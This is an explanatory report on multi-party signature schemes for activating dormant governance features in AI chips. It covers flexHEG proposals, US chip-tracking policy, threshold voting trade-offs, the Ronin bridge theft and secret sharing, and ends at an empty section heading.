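# Requiring several parties' signatures to activate governance features in AI chips

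## What activation means and who controls it today

AI chips are processors specialised for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Data centres link thousands of them into clusters, and very few companies can design or manufacture the most advanced chips. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that this makes chips a practical point of control for governments: officials can detect a large cluster, keep chips from a buyer and count the computation a chip performs, all of which is harder with data or algorithms. Some proposals go beyond controlling sales and would build governance features into the chip itself. These functions measure, report or restrict how the owner uses the chip.

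A manufacturer could sell chips with a governance feature installed but switched off. A signed command, called the activation message, would switch it on later. Under joint control, the chip would accept that message only if several parties had approved it, for example the members of a treaty, a national regulator and the manufacturer. Nobody has publicly shown a working system like this for AI chips, so evidence about how one would behave comes largely from proposals and other jointly controlled systems.

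### Metering, licensing and attestation

Metering means counting what a chip does. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, already has counters for floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic of AI training), memory accesses, power draw and traffic to other chips. Ansari (2026) reports this in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of 20 governance mechanisms, drawing on work by the research organisation RAND. Adding logic that stopped the chip at a limit set in a licence would turn these debugging aids into a governance meter. Ansari considers this the cheapest of three metering designs but also the weakest against a determined adversary, because firmware interfaces already expose the counters.

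Under licensing, a chip runs at full performance only while it holds an unexpired licence. RAND's "Offline Licensing" scheme, which Ansari also describes, would cut a chip's performance to 1% of its normal level once the licence expired. Intel On Demand, already on sale, uses a similar mechanism to unlock processor functions for customers who buy a licence.

Attestation is signed evidence from a chip about its own identity and state. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software uses it on the company's two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, to confirm that the components are genuine and their configuration is intact (TecnoAndroid, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*, 2026). Attestation and plain metering reduce the owner's privacy somewhat. Licensing is a greater imposition because it gives another party some control over the machine.

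Any of these features could ship dormant, and the reason to do so is that new hardware takes years to develop and spread. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip metering, and that the new chips would take another 4 years to spread widely enough. On those figures, a government that waited for a treaty before ordering the hardware would then wait another five and a half to eight years. Shipping the features dormant would let the engineering proceed separately from the diplomacy.

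The drawback is that buyers must accept a machine with a governance feature that someone else can turn on. This differs from Intel On Demand, where the customer wants the extra function and so has good reason to cooperate with the licence check. The owner of an AI chip will often prefer the governance feature to stay off, and may try to block the activation message or attack the circuit that reads it.

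### How a chip recognises a genuine command

A chip must be able to tell a real activation message from a forgery. The standard tool is a digital signature, a number attached to the message that only the holder of a secret can produce but anyone can check. The signer first generates two linked numbers: a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. The signer's computer then condenses the message into a short number called a hash and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. The recipient computes the hash again and uses the public key to test it against the signature.

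An example with small numbers shows how RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, works. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the message "switch on metering" has the hash 4. The signer raises 4 to the power 7, which gives 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The chip raises 16 to the power 3, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4. This matches the hash, so the chip accepts the message. If someone alters the message on the way and its hash becomes 5, the two numbers no longer match.

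Anyone who notices that 33 is 3 times 11 can work out the private key in this toy version. Real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which no existing computer can factor in a useful amount of time. Checking a signature takes little circuitry. Ansari describes an off-switch design by James Petrie in which the circuit for checking signatures under another scheme, ECDSA, takes about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 40,000 transistors, compared with 80 billion transistors in an H100.

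Manufacturers already use signatures to protect firmware, the low-level software that starts a chip and controls its functions. The manufacturer signs each release, and the chip runs only releases whose signature passes a check. An attacker who could replace the code that checks signatures would not need to forge one, so designers use a root of trust, a small part of the chip that checks signatures before other code runs and that later software cannot change. The factory typically writes the public key, or a hash of it, into read-only memory or burns it into microscopic fuses. When the chip powers on, the root of trust checks the first piece of firmware, that piece checks the next, and so on.

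The H100's root of trust relies on keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip at manufacture, and its start-up process verifies signed firmware. The chip can also produce attestation reports. For these, the chip instead signs with its own private key, and an outside party checks the signature.

Suppose a chip accepts activation messages under a single public key, and the manufacturer holds the matching private key. The chip checks only whether the signature is valid. The feature activates if the company's board approved the message after months of deliberation, but also if one employee with access to the signing machine acted alone, if an intruder copied the key and used it, or if a government ordered the company to sign and keep quiet about it. Whoever can get the key used, by right, theft or compulsion, therefore controls activation. The company's contracts and public promises may restrain the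 company, but they don't affect whether the chip accepts a signature.

The key that signs firmware matters more than the key that signs activation messages, because new firmware can replace the code that checks those messages. If a chip required five governments' signatures for activation but only one company's signature for firmware, that company would still control the chip.

### From approving training runs to approving rules

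In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues described two relevant mechanisms. The first, remote enforcement, is licensing with one decision-maker. A co-processor on the chip would hold a signed certificate, which a regulator would renew periodically and the chip producer would administer. If the certificate expired, the chip would slow down or stop. The second, multiparty control, applies to training runs, the long computations that produce a new AI model. The hardware and software would start processing a workload only after every party had cryptographically signed it. The signers might include government regulators, independent auditors or an international body, and their "votes" and "vetoes" would determine how anyone used large amounts of computing power. As a precedent, the paper cites the permissive action link, a lock on nuclear weapons that needs several authorised people to open it.

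Sastry and colleagues call the idea "speculative" and think that only extreme scenarios might justify it. They are also openly divided about its effect on power. Requiring several signatures makes it harder for a lone actor to do something with enormous consequences for everyone else, but it also gives each veto holder enormous power over technical progress. They point to cases in which well-meant veto rights blocked the goals they were supposed to serve. Signers also need information about a training run to judge it, and the developer may regard those details as trade secrets. Sastry and colleagues suggest that zero-knowledge proofs, which establish a claim without revealing the data behind it, might help, but they leave this to future research.

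Much of the worry about requiring signatures to approve training runs does not apply to activating a chip feature. A developer may start many runs, and signers would have to examine each one. An activation message is sent rarely, perhaps once for a given feature, and its signers judge whether circumstances call for the feature, so they do not need to see anyone's model or data. If signers do not respond, a training run cannot start, which hurts the developer, while chips awaiting activation keep working as sold, which hurts whoever wanted the feature on.

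The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) proposals of August 2024 moved the idea from workloads towards rules. A memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), proposes a chip whose compliance check nobody can bypass without destroying the device, and whose rules decision-makers can change without new hardware. The rules would come out of a multilateral process and reach the chips in periodic broadcasts, for instance through "multisignature contracts". One rule the memo lists would require an unexpired licence for computations of a certain size.

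*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an interim report from the same month, describes the design in more detail. An auxiliary secure processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, inside an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor would accept new firmware only if at least k of n authorised parties (a quorum) had signed it. This would put joint control at the firmware level, where a single-key design is most exposed.

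The interim report also considers making updates compulsory, say every three months, and blocking any chip that doesn't receive one. Chips would then be blocked if the signers failed to sign an update. Petrie and colleagues also see a danger that a quorum could use forced updates to tighten the rules without limit. They propose permanently approving one version of the firmware that every chip could revert to. That version would enforce only a minimal baseline ruleset, which might only cap the size of a cluster.

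David "davidad" Dalrymple, a co-author of the interim report, restated flexHEG as a list of requirements in a February 2025 talk. Under the requirements in *flexHEG* (Dalrymple, 2025), the owner must be able to trust the chip never to leak or corrupt the owner's data, whatever firmware is installed later. The governing authority must be able to trust the chip to refuse forbidden computations, even if a foreign state covertly helps the owner. The chip may withhold computing power only under policies that the authority has openly published, so that the authority has no secret way to restrict it. The mechanism should also work on a machine with no outgoing connection.

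Several of his requirements concern the signers. Policies should be updatable "every 10 minutes maybe", so that the mechanism can be used in an emergency. There should be "a quorum to change the quorum", which would let a scheme start with one or a few governments and add others later without a new generation of chips. An update should be able to permanently rule out certain future policies, which would let the signers make promises they cannot later break. He also asks for hardware that supports post-quantum cryptography, since quantum computers may threaten current signature schemes within a chip's lifetime.

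These demands conflict. Ten minutes is far too short for several governments to deliberate, so fast updates would in practice require them to decide in advance or delegate to officials on duty, and delegation weakens the protection that having many signers is meant to provide. The provision for widening the quorum also does not guarantee shared control. A scheme that starts under one government becomes multilateral only if that government later signs the change, and the cryptography cannot force it to sign.

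The 2025 flexHEG reports kept the architecture but renamed the secure processor a "guarantee processor". According to Ansari's account of them, operating licences would need approval from all, or a majority, of a defined set of governments, and the processor would use an open-source root of trust, such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, so that outsiders could audit it. Ansari objects that a single enclosed processor is a single point of failure, and that nobody has published figures on how much passing all of a chip's traffic through it would reduce performance.

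Ansari's April 2026 review is the most recent assessment of progress on these mechanisms. It grades each one on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" down to "speculative". Multiparty cryptographic control of training runs is rated "speculative", and no prototype exists. Ansari lists as open how to manage the keys, what to do if a signatory does not respond, who selects the signatories, and how much delay approval would add before a run starts. The flexHEG architecture as a whole is rated one step higher, in a category that Ansari defines by the lack of working prototypes. In 2024, the memo's view was that a concerted effort could demonstrate compelling prototypes by the end of 2025.

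The grade for joint control needs careful interpretation because Ansari's entry covers both the signing of individual training runs and the flexHEG operating licences. The question of delay hardly matters for a dormant feature, since activation can usually wait hours or days, but the other three questions still apply in full. The underlying components are more developed than joint control itself. Ansari rates cryptographic licensing that builds on existing commercial chip security as near-term, though resistance to a hostile state with physical access to the chip still needs research.

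### The position in late 2026

US policy has meanwhile focused on locating chips, mainly out of concern about smuggling to China. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers specialising in AI computing to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Commerce Department. The tool already covers more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

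In Fleet Intelligence, an open-source program on the customer's servers reads data from the chips and sends it to a cloud service run by Nvidia. TecnoAndroid describes the program's access as read-only, so it can report and attest but cannot restrict a chip. Nvidia has not said when the requirement takes effect or exactly how it will check locations in an audit. It also has not disclosed any penalties for providers that fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

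The Chip Security Act would write this sort of duty into law. It would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, and chipmakers would have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Members of Congress introduced the act in May 2025, and by early December 2026 it was close to passing as part of the annual defence bill. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed, gave it on 3 December, as Maggie Eastland reported in *Business Standard*. Congress still had to release and pass the final bill.

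The Chip Security Act may not require any change to the chips. The text that a House committee passed in March 2026 accepts software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, including periodic on-site audits (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a draft of the bill avoided mandatory kill switches and left more invasive measures, such as slowing a chip down, to a feasibility study.

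Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the act, wants to go further. In 2025 he told Reuters that he planned a bill to prevent chips from starting up without a proper export licence. According to Infobae's account of an interview he gave to MIT Technology Review, he now intends to introduce a proposal in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced processors, with each processor verifying its licence before it connects. Of the US measures, only this proposal would create a licensing feature in the sense used here. Infobae notes that the Chip Security Act would show where a diverted chip is but would not allow anyone to disable it.

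None of these measures, as publicly described, requires joint control. Nvidia runs Fleet Intelligence, and the Commerce Department would administer the Chip Security Act. Foster has so far tied his licences to US export controls. If his bill passed in that form, chips around the world would depend on one government's permission.

In December 2025, when Nvidia was preparing its location software, TRT World reported that China's top cybersecurity regulator had questioned the company over whether such features could act as backdoors, hidden means for the United States to access secure systems. Nvidia firmly denies this. The software was an optional update that the customer installs, and it is very different from a remote switch. It estimates a chip's location from the delay in the chip's communication with Nvidia's servers.

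Still, Nvidia's denial covers only what the company has built and what it intends. A US order could one day make it sign something else, and a foreign buyer has no technical protection against that on a chip that trusts one company's key. Petrie and colleagues anticipated the same objection to flexHEG. They proposed publishing the whole design for audit, letting the owner review what enters and leaves the chip, and adding the quorum rule. Publishing the design addresses the fear of a hidden function, but a buyer may also fear a visible function under one government's command. Only the quorum addresses that fear, and only for countries that trust enough of the signers.

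## Choosing what needs joint approval, who signs and how many must agree

A chip with dormant features would have to accept commands from signers to activate those features, switch them off, change rules, renew licences and replace signers. A k-of-n threshold, like the one proposed for flexHEG firmware, could govern any of these commands. If too few signers agree, the consequences depend on the command.

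| Act | If no quorum forms | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Activating attestation | The feature stays off and chips work as sold | Parties that wanted evidence about the chips |
| Activating metering | The feature stays off and nobody receives a reliable count of use | Parties that wanted to enforce a limit on computation |
| Activating licensing | Chips keep running without a licence | Parties that wanted the power to stop chips |
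| Changing the rules | The old rules stay in force for as long as their authorisation lasts | Anyone the old rules serve badly |
| Renewing licences | Chips slow down or stop when their current licences expire | Chip owners and their customers |
| Switching a feature off | The feature stays on; if it is licensing, chips go on needing renewals | Chip owners |
| Changing the signers | The old list stays, including any signer that has lost its key or left the treaty | Everyone who depends on the list |

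Once licensing is activated, an owner's chips stop working when their licences expire unless the signers renew them, whereas before activation the chips keep working if the signers do nothing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a licence that could contain the chip's identity, an expiry date, and the signature of a regulator or the other party to an agreement. An operator could carry the licence to the chip on a physical drive, so even a chip with no internet connection could have its licence renewed, but the signers would still have to sign. Because activating licensing commits the signers to a long series of renewal votes, they need to settle the renewal rule before they vote to activate it.

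### Matching the threshold to the act

The flexHEG reports of April 2025 propose that a chip require different numbers of signatures for different commands. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that an update to the whole system might need a supermajority, while a smaller majority could change a parameter within a set range. Under this rule, the smaller majority could move a metering limit between two agreed values but could not add a new kind of restriction. The range limits the harm that a mistaken or captured majority can do, so changes within it need fewer signatures.

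In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) combine two rules for treaties. All signers, whom they call "approvers", must agree to change the rules, but some fraction of them, such as a majority, can prolong the rules already in force. Requiring unanimity for changes is meant to ensure that a new restriction reflects a shared view of a danger and not one group's politics. Prolonging the rules takes fewer signatures because chips lock down when their authorisation runs out, and an approver who could cause that alone might demand almost anything in return for signing.

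For operating licences, the same report considers an even lower threshold, where a chip would accept a licence from any one of several major states. All of those states would have to withhold their licences to stop the chip, which protects owners against a hostile majority. But one friendly government could also keep an offender's chips running, so a treaty that relied on withholding licences as a penalty could hardly use this arrangement. The opposite arrangement, in which one authority can disable chips on its own, creates what Ansari calls "a single point of geopolitical leverage" that many states will find unacceptable.

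*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) arrives at a similar asymmetry in a theoretical model of a different problem. Members of a community contribute funds for or against a deployed AI agent, and a signed compute licence carries out the result. The agent needs more net support to start than to continue. If the required margins were 50 and 20, for instance, an agent with net support of 35 could continue but not start. The gap keeps small changes in support from repeatedly switching the authorisation on and off, as could happen with a single threshold. Owners of licensed chips would want the same protection, because they could not plan a data centre around a permission that lapses whenever one signer wavers.

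Attestation needs less protection than licensing. Aarne and Petrie point out that users of their verification mechanisms would always know what they were verifying and could refuse. They also think voluntary updates are enough for a chip that only attests, because each report identifies the set of guarantees it relates to. For attestation alone, a low threshold or even the owner's consent might be enough. Metering is harder to classify, because adding a limit turns the count into a restriction. The signers could reasonably require more signatures to let the counter halt a chip than to switch it on.

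A high threshold adds little protection if fewer signers can achieve the same result another way. Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, allowed 7 of 12 key holders to upgrade its software after a delay. A second rule, with a higher threshold, was meant to let the same 12 key holders stop a malicious upgrade before it took effect. According to an analysis on Goverland, once seven of them agree on a bad upgrade, the other five are too few to stop it, so the effective threshold was still 7 of 12.

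A chip's designers could easily repeat this mistake in the rules for changing the list of signers. Suppose activation needs 4 of 5 signers but changing the list needs only 3. Three signers could then replace the other two with allies and get the fourth signature from one of those allies. Changing the list therefore has to require at least as many signatures as any action the new signers can approve. Requiring every signer to agree would be awkward, because a signer that had lost its key could never approve its own replacement.

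Switching a feature off should take more signatures than the opponents of its activation can supply. After a 3-of-5 activation, two signers may still oppose the feature, and if two signatures were enough to switch it off, they could undo the decision the same day. In general, a k-of-n activation can leave n−k opponents, so switching the feature off needs to require at least n−k+1 signatures. Requiring exactly that number has some appeal, because any group large enough to have prevented activation could then switch the feature off later.

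Scroll, another network built on Ethereum, had to correct its rule for restarting after an emergency pause. A small group could pause the whole network, but only a majority of its security council, a body of trusted key holders, could restart it. A minority of the council could therefore have kept the network stopped by refusing to agree. Scroll fixed this by giving a minority the power to restart, according to the *Stage 1 requirements update* from L2BEAT, an organisation that assesses the security of such networks. If chip licensing included an emergency halt, its designers would face the same choice, and the Scroll case favours making it easier to resume than to stay stopped.

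### What a threshold withstands

Under a k-of-n threshold, any k of the n signers can approve an action, so a thief with k−1 keys is still one signature short. If the signers lose n−k keys, the remaining k can still approve. One more loss or refusal blocks approval, so the smallest blocking group has n−k+1 members. A 3-of-5 threshold withstands two stolen keys and two lost ones, but three refusals block approval. L2BEAT's *Stages update* uses the same count when it treats four members as enough to block a council that needs 10 of its 13 members to act.

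A major state needs at least n−k+1 votes to block new rules by itself, where n is the total number of votes and k is the number needed to pass a rule. Aarne and Petrie write that it needs at least n−k, which is one too low. If there are five votes and the threshold is three, a state with two votes cannot block a rule, because the other three votes are enough to pass it. The state needs three, so a negotiator who relied on the published formula would end up one vote short of a veto.

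A rule that requires signatures from k of n keys can withstand the theft of k−1 keys or the loss of n−k. These two numbers add up to n−1, so if the list of keys is fixed, raising the threshold by one lets the rule withstand one more theft but one fewer loss. Improving protection against both requires a longer list.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose that over some period each key has a 5% chance of being misused, through theft or by an official acting without authority, and a 10% chance of being unavailable when a decision is due. Suppose also that the keys fail independently. These figures are illustrative, and no one has measured them for AI chips.

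Under 2-of-3, an unauthorised approval requires the misuse of at least two keys. There are three possible pairs, so the probability is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.73%. Approval is blocked if at least two signers are unavailable, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. Under 3-of-3, an unauthorised approval requires the misuse of all three keys, which has a probability of 0.05³, but one unavailable signer is enough to block approval, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9³. The same method gives the other rows.

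| Rule | Unauthorised approval | Blockage |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 5% | 10% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 2.8% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.0125% | 27.1% |
| Manufacturer AND regulator AND 2 of 3 treaty members | about 0.0018% | about 21% |

Both 2-of-3 and 3-of-5 make unauthorised approval and blockage less likely than a single key does, so joint control does not have to make deadlock more likely. Requiring unanimity does make deadlock more likely. Moving from 3-of-5 to 3-of-3 makes unauthorised approval about nine times less likely but blockage about 32 times more likely. Requiring 4-of-5 makes both less likely than 3-of-3 does.

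In the last row, the manufacturer and the regulator each hold a veto, so the chance of approval is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.972, or about 79%. This arrangement resists theft only slightly better than 4-of-5 and is more than twice as likely to deadlock. It does guarantee that two particular parties have consented, a benefit the table does not show. A government might want that guarantee for political reasons, or because it doubts that the other signers would notice a technical mistake, but it should understand that the guarantee brings a higher risk of deadlock.

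A signing threshold that seems safe for activation may be far too strict for licences that need frequent renewal. An activation message has to succeed only once, and signers who miss a date can usually try again. Licences must be renewed repeatedly, and chips stop if the signers miss a deadline. Petrie and Aarne use a three-month licence as an example. If each renewal had the 0.86% risk of blockage under 3-of-5, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure would be about 3.4% in a year and about 16% over five years. Under 3-of-3, it would be about 72% in the first year. Signers could reduce these risks by starting each renewal early.

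Letting any one of five signers renew a licence would cut the chance of blockage to 0.001%, but it would raise the chance of an unauthorised renewal to about 23%, because a thief would need only one of the five keys. Whether that risk is tolerable depends on what the licence is for. A wrongful renewal keeps a chip running when others wanted it stopped, which is serious if the chip belongs to a treaty violator but harmless if its owner has done nothing wrong.

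Adding signers also requires a higher threshold. If a 3-of-5 scheme added four signers but still required three signatures, the chance of unauthorised approval would rise from 0.12% to 0.84%, because a thief could use any three of the nine keys.

### Signers who fail together

All of these probabilities assume that the keys fail independently. That assumption failed badly in 2022, when thieves robbed the Ronin bridge. The bridge held money that players of the online game Axie Infinity had moved from Ethereum to Ronin, a blockchain built for the game. Five of nine validators, computers that different parties were supposed to run, had to sign each withdrawal. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) says that the network had chosen this arrangement to limit this sort of attack.

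Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, controlled four of the nine. A fifth belonged to the Axie DAO, the decentralised autonomous organisation associated with the game (Fortune, 2022). In November 2021, Sky Mavis was struggling with a flood of users and asked the DAO to help distribute free transactions. The DAO gave the company permission to sign various transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission.

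According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, a review of the theft, attackers deceived one Sky Mavis employee to get into the company's systems. They gained control of its four validators and then used the leftover permission to get the fifth signature. On 23 March 2022 they took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, in two transactions. The company had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals and discovered the theft six days later, when a user complained that they could not withdraw 5,000 ether. The FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking group.

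Ronin nominally required five of nine validators to sign, but a break-in at a single company was enough to satisfy the rule. With the illustrative figures above, the risk of unauthorised approval would be about 0.003% if all nine keys were independent, but at least 5%, the risk for a single key, if one company can produce five signatures. The attackers did not need to copy the fifth validator's key because they had access to a system that could request its signature.

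Ronin's experience also shows how requiring more signatures can reduce availability. It had set the threshold at five because some validators lagged behind the rest of the network or got stuck while catching up, so a higher number would have delayed withdrawals. After the theft, it raised the threshold to eight. That would have stopped the attackers, who had five signatures, but it also let any two validators block a withdrawal. If each validator were independently unavailable 10% of the time, the chance of a withdrawal being blocked would rise from about 0.09% under 5-of-9 to about 23% under 8-of-9.

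Ronin blamed the small number of validators and promised to add more, with a long-term goal of over 100. More validators help only if different parties control them. If Sky Mavis had run 60 of 100, it could still have met a majority threshold on its own.

A chip could just as easily count one company as several signers. Petrie and Aarne publish a short program for checking a k-of-n approval. It discards signatures from anyone not on the list, ignores a second signature from the same signer, checks each remaining one against that signer's public key, and stops once it has counted k valid signatures. It can't detect that one company holds four of the names on the list. Whoever draws up the list has to check for this beforehand by counting the organisations that control the keys instead of the keys themselves. The check should establish the smallest number of organisations an attacker would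 have to capture to assemble a quorum, and the smallest number that could block one.

For AI chips, the law is the most obvious link between signers. A manufacturer and its home country's regulator may be separate organisations, yet one government may be able to compel both. If the manufacturer, the regulator and one of the three treaty members all answer to the same state, then under the rule in the last row of the table that state controls three signatures and needs only one more, from either of the two remaining members. If the state has a 5% chance of misusing its power, the chance of unauthorised approval is 0.05 × 0.0975, or about 0.49%, roughly 270 times the figure for independent signers.

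The chance of blockage falls from 21% to about 11%, because the three linked signers tend to be available together. A scheme can therefore run more smoothly because its signers are not independent, so a drill in which everyone signs promptly is weak evidence that the signers would check one another.

Three ministries of one government that each hold a key may act as a single signer. Aarne and Petrie consider splitting a state's votes among several representatives who could disagree, but they expect that states would have an incentive to make their representatives vote as a bloc.

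Signers with no legal connection can still be linked by a shared supplier. Five governments might keep their keys in the same model of signing device or buy technical support from the same contractor. If there were a 1% chance that a shared flaw exposed all five keys, the risk of unauthorised approval under 3-of-5 would rise from 0.12% to about 1.1%. Adding a sixth government with the same device would barely reduce that 1% risk. Buying from another supplier would reduce it more but would be less convenient.

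The model also fails when signers refuse deliberately. The 10% figure assumes that signatures are missing by chance, because a machine is broken or an official is on holiday. A signer who expects to lose from a decision will refuse every time, and activation is most likely to come to a vote when somebody stands to lose from it. An opponent can also pay others to refuse. L2BEAT works through such an attack on a network whose operators could submit a false record of its funds, leaving the security council a limited time to reverse it. If the council needs 10 of 13 signatures to act, the attacker has to bribe four members to withhold their signatures, but if it needs all 13, bribing one is enough.

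For chips, the worst case may be a state that cheats and then refuses to sign. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that secretly discovers how to defeat the controls on a very large number of devices, then withholds its signature from any change to the rules, while everyone else remains bound by them. They think key states might reject the whole arrangement because this could happen. A threshold that lets the other signers proceed without the cheating state would stop it from blocking changes, but would also take away the veto of a state that has done nothing wrong.

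### Unanimity among a few, or a weighted vote

Aarne and Petrie focus on a small set of major states or blocs that must all sign any change of rules. They argue that each member's veto keeps the others from using the system for their own political ends, and that a larger and more diverse set gives more protection. But they acknowledge that the member most willing to run risks decides how much risk the whole system accepts, because no change can pass until that member is worried too. They also recognize that a larger set is more likely to include a member with a high tolerance for risk, and will take longer to agree in a field where the technology changes quickly.

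Their main alternative is a vote in which states hold different numbers of votes and a majority or supermajority decides. Its weakness is that states with enough votes between them could collude to throttle a type of chip or AI model used mainly by one rival, either out of hostility or to force a leading state to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to anticipate this and bargain for enough votes to block decisions by themselves, which would in effect restore the veto. They also grant that some people might want a supermajority to be able to overrule a single state, as a check on concentrated power. States might even accept this if they were unsure enough which of them would be overruled.

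A party's share of the votes may not reflect its power. If five states have 34, 33, 20, 8 and 5 votes and approval requires 67 of the 100, the first state has a veto because the others have only 66 votes together. The second state has one vote fewer but no veto, because the others have exactly 67. The first two can approve anything together. The smallest state's votes matter only when the second state refuses and all the others agree.

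For dormant features, the number of parties that must agree affects chip sales as well as later votes. A state that fears becoming the target of activation will buy chips more readily if it can veto the activation message. But the veto may also keep the feature from ever being activated, and then the parties that paid to build it into every chip get nothing for their money. Requiring only a supermajority makes the feature easier to activate but the chips harder to sell. Aarne and Petrie think states would tolerate losing their veto more easily if chips could fall back on a baseline ruleset that still permitted most ordinary work, though they doubt that major states would accept indefinite exclusion from frontier research.

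The United Nations Security Council combines both methods. A resolution can pass with six of its 15 members voting against it if no permanent member vetoes it, as *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement* notes. Nine votes are therefore enough, and blocking a resolution takes either one permanent member or seven others. A chip could enforce a similar rule by requiring nine signatures, including those of five named signers.

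A chip that copied the UN Security Council's voting rule would be stricter than the Council itself. In the Council, a permanent member that dislikes a resolution but does not want to stop it can abstain, whereas a chip that requires that member's signature would treat an abstention as a veto. Having the chip wait a week and proceed unless a veto arrives would not reliably solve this, because anyone who controls the chip's connections could block the veto. A member that merely does not object would therefore still have to sign, and its government would have to explain the signature at home.

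Who becomes a signer depends largely on leverage. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes multiparty control as "akin to distributing a veto" and discusses it as part of an agreement to restrict advanced chips to states that accept safeguards. Only a small group would need to participate actively in such an agreement, because the companies that dominate the supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. These governments could insist on being signers by refusing to supply chips that don't contain their keys.

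They are also allies, as Belfield points out. Signers drawn only from the supply chain would be likely to face the same political pressure at the same time, and would do little to reassure China. Belfield expects that large importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could also object to restrictions. He compares their complaint to an old one about the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, that it unfairly divides the world into those who may possess a technology and those who may not.

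For smaller states, Aarne and Petrie suggest a bloc that acts as one collective approver. The bloc would have the same veto as a great power, which gives states a reason to join. But it needs a rule for deciding when to sign. If all members must agree, the most reluctant government, perhaps out of dozens, could hold up approval for every chip the treaty covers. If a secretariat decides, its host country gains influence over the bloc's key. A vote among members avoids both extremes, but the voting threshold needs as much scrutiny as the main one.

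Companies might also get votes. Aarne and Petrie think some major multinationals could have enough leverage to negotiate one. The manufacturer is the strongest candidate, since it knows the hardware and could spot an activation message that would damage chips or disable more than the signers intended. But it also wants to sell chips, so it may oppose activations its customers dislike. Giving it one vote among several would add its knowledge at moderate risk. If its signature were required, however, it could block activation for commercial reasons, and its home government might end up with two vetoes instead of the one the treaty gave it.

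## Choosing the cryptographic scheme

Once the parties have settled on a rule such as 3-of-5, engineers have to turn it into something a chip can check. Each signer can sign separately, and the chip can count the signatures. Alternatively, the signers can hold pieces of one private key and combine them to sign. They can also use the pieces to produce a signature jointly without ever reassembling the key. The choice determines how easily one party could cheat, how hard it is to replace a signer, and whether anyone can tell afterwards who approved an activation.

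### Separate signatures

In a multisignature, each signer generates its own key pair and keeps the private key to itself. The chip stores the list of public keys and counts valid signatures, as in the short program by Petrie and Aarne. With Ed25519, a widely used elliptic-curve scheme, a public key takes 32 bytes and a signature takes 64. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the list takes 160 bytes and an activation message carries 192 bytes of signatures.

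The signers don't need to coordinate beyond agreeing on the text of the message. One government can sign on Monday, on a machine that has never been online, and another can add its signature on Thursday. The chip can also use the same list of keys with a different rule for each command, such as four signatures to activate a feature but two to renew a licence.

Multisignature becomes awkward when the list of signers changes, because every chip then has to receive and accept a new list, including chips in machines with no internet connection. A chip that misses the update still accepts signatures from a signer that has left.

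### Splitting one key and putting it back together

In 1979, Adi Shamir published the standard way to split a secret. It works because two points determine a straight line but one point doesn't. The arithmetic is modular, meaning that one keeps only the remainder after dividing each result by a fixed prime number, here 17.

Suppose the private key is 11 and any two of three parties should be able to recover it. A dealer picks a random slope, say 7, and forms the line f(x) = 11 + 7x, whose value at x = 0 is the key. The three parties receive the line's values at x = 1, 2 and 3. These are 18, 25 and 32, which leave remainders of 1, 8 and 15 when divided by 17.

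The first and third parties can now recover the key. The line rises from 1 at x = 1 to 15 at x = 3, so its slope is 14 / 2 = 7. Its value at x = 0 is therefore 1 − 7 = −6, which is 11 modulo 17, so the key is 11.

The first party alone learns nothing about the key. It knows that the line passes through 1 at x = 1, but each of the 17 possible keys fits that point with a different slope, and all the slopes were equally likely. For a threshold of three, the dealer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine, and for a threshold of k, a polynomial of degree k−1. A real elliptic-curve key uses a prime of about 76 digits instead of 17.

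To sign with a key split in this way, someone has to bring k shares to one machine and compute the key. Whoever controls that machine can then sign any message. If three governments put the key together once to activate metering, the government hosting the machine could copy the key and later activate licensing by itself. The threshold therefore protects the key only while it is in storage. Erasing the machine afterwards helps only if all the signers believe that nobody made a copy. The dealer is a similar weakness at the start, since whoever chose the line knows the key.

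### Signing without ever assembling the key

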